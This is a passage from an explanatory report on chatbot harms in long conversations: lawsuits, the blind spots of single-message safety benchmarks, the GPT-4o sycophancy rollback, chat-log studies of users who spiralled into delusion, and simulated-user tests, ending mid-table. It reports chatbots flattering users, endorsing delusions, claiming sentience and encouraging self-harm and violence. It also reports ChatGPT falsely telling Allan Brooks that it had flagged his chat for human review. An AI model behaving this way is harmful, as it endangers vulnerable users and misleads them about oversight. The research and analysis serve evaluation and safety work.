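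Google's first response to the Gavalas suit was much like OpenAI's. A spokesperson said Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

**Product or service.** OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Under strict product liability, the families must show that a defect in the product caused harm, but not that the company was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, the parents in *Raine* argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A customer who has seen ChatGPT recommend a crisis line once would probably expect it to do so again 300 turns later, so evidence that its safety behavior declined could help the Raines meet that test.

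If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely more on negligence, which concerns what a reasonably careful company would have done. What OpenAI knew would then matter more. A weakness in long conversations that the company had measured and left in place would be much more damaging to its defense than one it discovered afterward.

Character Technologies and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, partly because the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, they argued. On May 21, 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument "at least for now," in the words of AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). She left the companies free to raise it again. She let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress,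 according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

Conway's order allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply in a case about long conversations. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design, but a reply that validates a delusion late in such a conversation is both the alleged defect and the expression. A plaintiff would have to argue that the fault lies in the safeguards that failed to stop the reply.

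### Where the cases stood in early December 2026

Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's treatment of free speech.

Most of the California cases against OpenAI now belong to one coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. Coordination lets a single judge handle the shared evidence and legal disputes, but the suits remain separate and can still go to separate trials. A San Francisco Superior Court judge approved coordination on February 3, 2026, for twelve cases, including those of the Raines, Brooks and First County Bank. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate, while the Raines and the bank, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases and barred new motions over evidence until a coordinating judge took over.

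By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. The newer plaintiffs include the Habibs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who all sued on the same day in October. Hill and Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still central, and none of the suits appears to have a trial date yet.

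Lyons's federal suit over Soelberg's death is proceeding separately from the bank's case. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because the two overlapped, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that a jury could reach different answers on whether GPT-4o encouraged self-harm and whether it encouraged harm to another person, and that the duty to warn depends on what the company knew about each risk. The second point could matter beyond this case, because proof that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened for suicidal users in long conversations would not automatically prove that it knew the same about users with delusions of persecution. The ruling does not address whether any of the allegations are true.

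As of April 2026, Google had not yet filed an answer in the Gavalas suit, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, eight states sued on October 14 (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), and California sued in November. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so they amount to one set of allegations rather than eight independent investigations. Those eight states challenge OpenAI's safety claims and accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent.

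The states' main charge is about what OpenAI told the public, so they probably would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Failure rates may be more useful to them than to the families. If a company advertised a product as safe based on short tests, while its own results showed more failures in long conversations, it would have a hard time defending the advertisement.

### What the courts can bring to light

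The suits cannot show how common these harms are. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in their petition that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 33 suits is tiny by comparison. But most people who come to harm never sue, and nobody sues over a conversation that went well. This selection also affects comparisons over time. Cases brought because they ended badly will usually show conversations getting worse toward the end. Repeated exposure alone could produce that pattern, because some users would receive a run of unsafe replies shortly before a crisis, and their families would be the most likely to find a lawyer.

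Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, could provide better evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases expect it to include terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees. Courts can also order disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who accused him of stalking her. The deadline was April 17, about a week after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

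A complete log, unlike quotations, would make it possible to compare replies by date and by how far into a conversation they came. An expert could take every message in which Adam Raine disclosed suicidal thoughts, note its date and position in the conversation, and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing either. If the replies got worse later in conversations from the same week, that would be evidence of long-conversation decline in his case. If they changed in mid-February regardless of position, the rule change would be the better explanation. The logs of 33 plaintiffs would still come from a selected group, but they would show whether the same pattern recurred in people who used ChatGPT for very different things.

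Discovery could also reveal OpenAI's internal tests. The Raines allege that the company learned that safety declined in longer conversations either through testing before it released GPT-4o or in the months afterward. A dated test report would show which, and it would cover many simulated users instead of one real user.

The public may see little of this evidence. The full Raine transcripts are under seal, the logs in the stalking case went to the plaintiff's lawyers, and a settlement can end a case before any evidence is presented at trial. A verdict also would not settle whether ChatGPT's replies became less safe as conversations grew longer. A jury could hold OpenAI liable because the replies were unsafe from the first month, or clear it because a death had other causes, even if the replies got worse over time.

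## Why do short-prompt tests miss these failures?

The Raines allege that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-message tests and that it gave their son unsafe replies for months. Both could be true, because a short-prompt test covers only one message or a few turns of dialogue, and a model can do well on it and still fail someone who writes to it every day.

### How a standard safety test works

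Testers write a fixed list of harmful prompts, send each to the model in a new conversation, and collect one reply. A judge model, used in place of a human rater, labels each reply safe or unsafe. The score is either the percentage of replies labeled safe or the percentage labeled unsafe.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, built one of the best-known tests to give developers, buyers and regulators a common measure of chatbot safety. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, including suicide and self-harm. Some prompts are blunt requests, and others come with a thin excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A panel of judge models labels the replies. A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent," if no more than 0.1% of its replies are unsafe, a standard that no system met when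 the benchmark came out. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference system. "Good" means roughly as many unsafe replies as the reference, so a buyer can't tell from the grade alone how many that is.

Other tests are smaller. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model refuses 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a quick first check for severe faults, with 100 prompts in five areas. HELM Safety, a larger suite, includes those 100 prompts. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Scores that close to the maximum no longer separate the leading models well.

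Ghosh and colleagues say their first version leaves out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated use. It would therefore be a mistake to read a grade as evidence about months of use. Salmani and Lewis point out that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models rely on evaluations without explicitly addressing the limits of single-message tests.

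### Small failure rates over many replies

Suppose a chatbot's per-reply failure rate is 0.1%, just good enough for "Excellent," and never changes. If each reply fails independently, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 1% for 10 replies (20 turns) and 39% for 500 replies (1,000 turns), although the model is no less safe at the end than at the start. By the Raines' count of more than 300 chats a day in April, Adam would have received 500 replies in less than two days.

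A model with a low failure rate will often get through a test without failing, so a perfect score doesn't remove the problem. Statisticians account for this by calculating the highest failure rate at which a test would still show no failures 5% of the time. After *N* replies without a failure, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The table gives this limit for several test sizes, with the risk it would imply over 500 replies.

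| Test replies, none of them unsafe | Upper limit on the per-reply failure rate | Chance of at least one unsafe reply in 500 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (SimpleSafetyTests, prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders) | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 (all of SimpleSafetyTests) | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (one AILuminate hazard) | 0.3% | 78% |
| 12,000 (all of AILuminate) | 0.025% | 12% |
| 149,000 | 0.002% | 1% |

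These are upper limits, so a model with 1,000 clean replies may well have a failure rate far below 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are as hard for the model as the messages people send. It should count only replies to messages that carry some risk. If 50 of a person's 500 messages are risky, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 5% at a failure rate of 0.1% and 14% at a rate of 0.3%.

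The weakest assumption is that unsafe replies occur independently. A model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one unsafe reply may make the next more likely. Suppose failures come in runs of ten, with the same average rate of 0.1%. Only about 5% of 500-reply conversations would then contain any unsafe replies, but those that did would typically contain ten in a row. The simple formula would therefore overstate how many users see unsafe replies and understate how many those users see.

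### When the failure rate rises with depth

If the failure rate stays constant throughout a conversation, a short test can still give the correct average rate per reply, and the error comes from reading that as a rate per person. If the rate rises as the conversation gets longer, as it did in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the short test also gets the average per reply wrong.

Suppose the rate of unsafe replies climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 2% at the 500th. The average over the conversation is then about 1%, ten times what a test of first replies would find. A person who had 100 such conversations would receive about 525 unsafe replies instead of the 50 expected from the test. Even a test with a million single prompts would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

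Even if long conversations are rare, they can greatly raise the overall failure rate. Suppose 99 conversations in 100 have five replies each and the other one has 500. The long conversation contains about half of all the replies, and the average failure rate across all replies is nearly 0.6%, about six times the test result.

### Messages that look harmless alone

A test that sends one message at a time needs prompts that are recognizably dangerous on their own. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are so clear-cut that real users may not often send them. Many risky messages in a long conversation look harmless on their own, such as Martin's request for tips on working through the night, which he made after he had stopped taking his tablets.

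A judge model that reads only the request and the reply would pass a helpful list of tips, even if the earlier conversation made those tips dangerous. SORRY-Bench's judge receives only that pair. AILuminate's guidelines tell human raters to lean toward marking truly ambiguous content as benign, which is sensible when there is no earlier conversation to consult. Showing the judge the whole conversation would supply that context but could introduce another error. Salmani and Lewis warn that an increasingly hostile conversation may affect how a judge scores it, so a judge could label the same reply differently at depth 10 and depth 100.

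Tests can also miss failures because they define an unsafe reply too narrowly. Under AILuminate's standard, a reply about suicide fails if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. A reply that ignores someone's distress and changes the subject would pass, even though it falls well short of the care OpenAI and Anthropic say they train for.

A model can improve at recognizing a crisis in the moment and still miss one that develops gradually. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, the Stanford lab's director, praised GPT-5's advice on particular conditions but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

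### Harm that is not in any one reply

Even a judge that read everything would miss some harm if it labeled replies one at a time. Suppose a chatbot is slightly too encouraging about Martin's business idea. It does this 60 times over three weeks, and by the end he has quit his job. No sensible rater would call any of the 60 replies unsafe, so the chatbot gets a perfect score. To find the harm, a tester would have to compare Martin's beliefs at the start with his beliefs at the end.

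Stanford HAI notes that relational harms like these fall outside most AI safety frameworks, which focus on risks such as factual errors and toxic output. Short tests can cover part of this gap. The same report describes INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts about companionship, on which the tested models encouraged attachment more often than they maintained boundaries. Such a test can reveal a model's tendency to flatter or act as a friend, but it can't show how 60 flattering replies affect a person.

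### People at risk are a small share of users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), put the 0.07% at 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

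These are large numbers of people, but their messages are a tiny share of the traffic. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier caught that one message but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would produce about ten false alarms for each real case. OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a rare disease and cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Expert judgment is also imperfect, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

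For this reason, OpenAI also tests its models on cases chosen because a model is likely to get them wrong. On more than 1,000 conversations related to psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time and the October version 92%. Such tests are good for measuring improvement, but OpenAI says their error rates do not represent ordinary use. The October version's 8% failure rate therefore can't be used in the formula for repeated exposure to calculate a real person's risk.

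Trials with ordinary users can also miss these failures because they include few people at risk. A one-week trial with 10,000 people would include about 15 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A new model could respond worse to all of them without visibly changing average satisfaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed most of the checks OpenAI had at the time. It combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI wrote afterward that each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

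Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. In a small user trial, people preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

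OpenAI also had experts talk with the model before release, in what it called "vibe checks," and some of them said that it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be accurate if the discussion took place outside formal testing. After a favorable user trial, OpenAI released the model despite some experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

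The rollout finished on a Friday, and users quickly complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behavior, including personality and reliability, can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good.
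- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The May list of changes does not mention conversation length.

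The episode is not always good evidence against short tests, because this model flattered people from the first reply. One user exposed the fault by asking about a "soggy cereal cafe" as a business idea, which takes a single message. The failure was in OpenAI's choice of what to test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and a similar one might well have caught the problem.

The user trial is more relevant to long-term harm. It treated daily use of the chatbot as a good sign, but someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot also returns every day, so a trial scored this way can count harm as success. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, conceded part of this point, saying the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

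The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, is arguably the more worrying one. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. People spotted HH's flattery in a weekend, but a milder version of the same fault could encourage someone's false belief for months without causing an outcry.

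### Slow effects and frequent releases

GG and HH came out about four weeks apart, and GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year came roughly ten weeks apart on average. Harm that takes three months to develop can't show up in testing for one of these updates unless the company delays the release by three months.

Studies of users can also take so long that the model is replaced before the results are ready. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though heavy use may not have caused them. If researchers had begun a similar study on the day GG came out, HH would have replaced it at about the time they finished. In a three-month study, participants would probably have used more than one model, unless OpenAI had kept an old version running for them. By the time such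 a study had results, most people would no longer be using the model it described. Simulated users can complete a long conversation in hours, but researchers can't use them to measure effects such as lost sleep or friendships.

A company can instead watch for slow harm after releasing a model, but only if it searches for that harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it was poorly placed to notice this kind of harm before or after a release.

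### What short tests do well

Short tests are quick to run. Xie and colleagues trained a small judge model that scores a full set of replies in about ten seconds on a single graphics processor and agrees with human raters more than 80% of the time. This let them compare over 50 models and try 20 ways of rewording the prompts, including slang, misspellings and other languages. Long conversations take far more computation because the model must process the earlier messages again for each reply. At 200 tokens a message, a conversation with 500 replies requires about 50 million input tokens, compared with 100,000 for 500 single prompts. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, but the gap remains large.

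Short-prompt tests are also easy to repeat. Every model gets the same prompts, so a difference in scores is fairly easy to interpret. Long conversations with two models usually diverge after the first reply, and by turn 100 the models may be answering quite different messages.

Some faults are severe enough to show up without a long conversation. When Vidgen and colleagues tested 15 models in 2023 without a system prompt, the worst gave unsafe replies to 69 of the 100 prompts. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety cut the unsafe share across all the models from 25% to 16%. Short tests can give developers useful results like these quickly, but Vidgen and colleagues say that a model with a clean score may still have risks the test didn't find.

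Newer models can still fail simple checks. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) tested whether models protect information and respect access rules in very simple tasks. It argues that a model should pass before anyone deploys it, although passing doesn't guarantee safety. Even leading models scored below 100%, and models did worse when the prompt also contained harmless, distracting text. A short test can therefore detect some effects of surrounding text, but not the effects of hundreds of turns.

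## What do the chat logs of harmed users show?

Chat logs include the hundreds of messages that can come before a bad reply, which short tests leave out. Some people who were harmed have given their logs to researchers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the first in-depth study of such logs, from 19 people.

### How the researchers got and coded the logs

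Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran an online survey to collect chat logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They got other logs through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community, and through journalists who had already investigated the events. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. Because of that last criterion, the study can't show how many harmed users become delusional.

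The 19 logs hold 391,562 messages (counted here as turns) in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, the mean is about 82, and the longest has 5,067. A minority of very long conversations therefore holds most of the messages, while the shorter half of the conversations holds at most 9%. Two participants account for 48% of all messages, so this is largely a study of a few people's very long conversations. A test with seven replies per dialogue would match the median conversation in length but would be much shorter than the conversations that hold most of the messages.

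The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit the message, from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about harm and a few others.

To check Gemini's labels, team members coded 560 messages without seeing its answers. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.61 among the humans. Most of Gemini's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 of the 369 messages that the raters had rejected, but missed only 8 of the 191 matches they had found.

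### Flattery and claims of sentience

The overall reliability hides large differences between codes. This table gives the rate of several chatbot behaviors and, for the messages in the check that Gemini flagged, how many the raters confirmed:

| Chatbot behavior | Share of chatbot messages (average over participants) | Flags confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
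| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misstates its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

About one in five chatbot messages presented the chatbot as having feelings or consciousness, and such messages appeared in all but one of the logs. This figure is among the most reliable. The 37.5% figure for grand significance is much less reliable. If raters would confirm only 4 in 13 flags throughout, the true rate would be closer to 12%, although a sample of 13 messages is too small for a precise estimate.

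Moore and colleagues group six codes as sycophancy. They report that the share of chatbot messages with at least one of these codes is above 70% in one place and above 80% in another. The category is broad and includes restating what someone has just written, which a good listener also does.

Averaging over participants keeps the heaviest users from dominating the rates. For example, romantic interest appears in about a fifth of all chatbot messages when they are pooled but in only 9.1% for the average participant, because a disproportionate share of it came from the heaviest users' chats. All 19 users expressed romantic interest at least once, and 15 did so in at least five messages.

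After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The baseline is the average over all the logs, so part of the increase only reflects how romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations.

### Replies to people in crisis

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged with the most sensitive codes. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing thoughts of violence toward others. The study then looked at the three messages after each of these, which usually include two chatbot replies.

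After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (The paper also gives 17% for encouragement in one passage, which may be a slip, since that is the rounded figure for discouragement.)

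The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies. In the validation sample, raters confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating self-harm and three of ten for facilitating violence. A flag right after a genuine crisis message is probably more reliable than one elsewhere, but the true rates could still be well below 9.9% and 33.3%. Some replies clearly fit the labels. One user believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

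Only three participants wrote five or more messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and two wrote that many expressing violent thoughts. The percentages therefore describe how chatbots treated a handful of people. They do show that the same kind of disclosure could get a careful reply or a dangerous one. Moore and colleagues do not report how far into a conversation each reply came, so it is unclear whether the dangerous replies came later than the careful ones, as in OpenAI's hotline example.

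### Which behaviors went with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues did study length in another way. For each code, they fitted a regression to every message that the code could apply to:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The exponential of β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the code to the length without it, at the same relative position. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long for romantic interest from either side, and more than 50% longer for claims of sentience.

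Because the regression holds relative position fixed, it mostly measures whether a behavior is more common in long conversations than in short ones. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while halfway through one of 20, 10 remain. The result would be much the same whether romance kept people writing or conversations only turned romantic after several hundred messages, so it doesn't show that romance keeps people talking. The regression also compares messages from different people without adjusting for how much each person tends to write, so two or three romantic users with very long conversations could produce much of the effect.

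If conversations turned romantic only after many turns, that could be a form of long-conversation decline. Moore and colleagues say that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns, but their regression does not measure how the rate of such replies changes as a conversation gets longer.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known log belongs to Allan Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI. In May 2025 he became convinced he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day on average.

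Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, ran the transcript through automated classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT and released publicly. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, Futurism reported. Judging how unusual this was would require running similar classifiers on ordinary long conversations. If these figures are accurate, ChatGPT probably wasn't careful for long at the start. It seems to have agreed with Brooks nearly all along, while what he asked it to agree with became more extreme, so his case doesn't look much like a safeguard wearing down over time.

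After Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation. It also falsely claimed that it had submitted critical flags from within the session and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and still found the messages convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to flag conversations for review. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

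Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff, describing the harm and quoting the chat. According to Adler, their answers were mostly generic and included advice on personalization settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini. He had switched to a different model as well as a new conversation, so Gemini's answer doesn't show how much the length of the three-week conversation mattered. Asking ChatGPT the same question in an empty conversation, with memory turned off, would have been a cleaner test.

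### How rare these patterns are in ordinary use

The logs of harmed users cannot show how often other users have such exchanges. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, discussed earlier, gives a better idea. Its main sample was about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarizes patterns in conversations without showing anyone the users' text. They rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment, meaning distortion of the user's beliefs, values or actions. They rated only the potential, because a single conversation rarely shows what a person later believed or did.

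Severe cases were rare. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, reports severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, their value judgments in 1 in 2,100 and their actions in 1 in 6,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

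These figures can't be compared directly with Moore and colleagues' finding that 29.4% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so a conversation of 5,000 messages counts the same as a single question about a recipe.

Some of what Clio found in ordinary traffic resembles the harmed users' logs. Claude emphatically confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and some users appeared to have acted on conspiracy theories it had validated. Others sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it. Users treated Claude as an authority over their lives in conversations as short as 6 exchanges (12 turns), though others ran to more than 100.

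People tended to like these conversations at the time. In the user-rated set, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The evidence for an increase over 2025 also comes from this set, because a one-week sample is too short to show a trend.

Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Anthropic has published several unflattering results here, but outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic has acknowledged that independent researchers usually have to rely on either company analyses, which often address questions the company chose, or public datasets, which may not reflect how most people use AI. It has piloted a program in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on Claude usage data.

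### What a log leaves out

Moore and colleagues have long chat histories from a few harmed people, and Sharma and colleagues have single conversations from many people. Both lack a comparison group of people who used a chatbot as heavily as the 19 participants but came to no harm. If chatbots also affirmed that group in 65% of messages, flattery alone could not explain why only the participants became delusional, whereas a figure of 30% would make the evidence that flattery contributed much stronger.

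Without a comparison, it is also hard to tell what effect conversation length has. Someone who is frightened, lonely or unable to sleep may write more, so a long conversation can be a result of distress as well as a cause. Someone who has been awake for four nights has more time to message the chatbot and more to tell it. Their worst messages would then fall in their longest conversation even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on them.

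The logs can also be incomplete in ways that overrepresent agreeable replies. ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message, and its exported files keep each version as a branch. Moore and colleagues had to analyze one branch, usually the one the user had last kept. If someone rejected a careful answer and asked for another, the analyzed log would contain only the replacement.

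Choosing conversations because they went badly makes a model look worse than it usually is. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write new replies to conversation histories from 18 participants. GPT-4o had also written most of the original replies, but far fewer of the new ones were delusional or sycophantic. The researchers expected a drop because replies vary partly by chance and they had picked conversations with bad replies. Missing system prompts and memory may explain some of the remaining drop.

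### A comparison within each person's log

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) works around the missing comparison group by comparing each person with themselves, using logs from the same 19 people. It tests whether a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next ones, after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. If these people would have become just as delusional with any chatbot, its replies should add nothing to the prediction.

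Their statistical model follows four paths of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each to itself. A delusional message adds to a running total for its path, and that total fades each time the influenced party takes a turn. A coefficient, β, converts the total into a change in the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns by the party influenced | Average effect on log-odds |
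|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The statistical model fit significantly worse without the path from chatbot to user, so the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The largest average effect was the chatbot's effect on itself, at 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

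This answers part of the selection problem, since a person's general tendency toward delusion cannot alone explain why the chatbot's latest replies improve the prediction. It doesn't establish cause, because a change of subject could affect both parties at once. For example, the user and the chatbot could both send delusional messages while discussing a secret theory of physics, then stop when the subject changes. The labels may also exaggerate the link. The model that labeled each message could see the three before it, so a delusional reply could make the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would be stronger evidence, but that inducing such delusions would be unethical.

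Given these half-lives, the effect of one delusional chatbot reply on later ones falls to about a sixteenth after ten more chatbot replies, so something must keep renewing a spiral that lasts 1,000 turns. The spiral could begin at turn 10 as easily as at turn 400. The model has no term for conversation length, so it can't show whether a chatbot becomes more likely to endorse a delusion for the first time as the conversation gets longer.

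## Do controlled tests show safety falling as conversations lengthen?

Chat logs can't show whether a chatbot's replies would have gotten worse with a different user, because nobody can rerun a real person's three weeks of conversation with one thing changed. Researchers can do this with a simulated user. In most of the experiments they published in 2026, unsafe replies became more common as the conversation went on. In a few, some commercial models became more careful while others got worse, even though all received the same messages.

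### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. In each test, one copy of a model played the chatbot and another copy played a user with a harmful aim. The user sought specialized medical advice that should come from a professional in half of the tests, and dangerous information about weapons in the other half. The user persisted but used no special tricks. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

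In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternatives for every message. This produced a tree of 2,048 conversations, and the classifier scored every reply in it. Such a tree doubles in size with each message, so for the long conversations Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and aim. The short conversations ended at the sixth reply (depth 11 by their count) and the long ones at the 51st (depth 101). The table shows the share of replies that were safe.

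| Model | Aim | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
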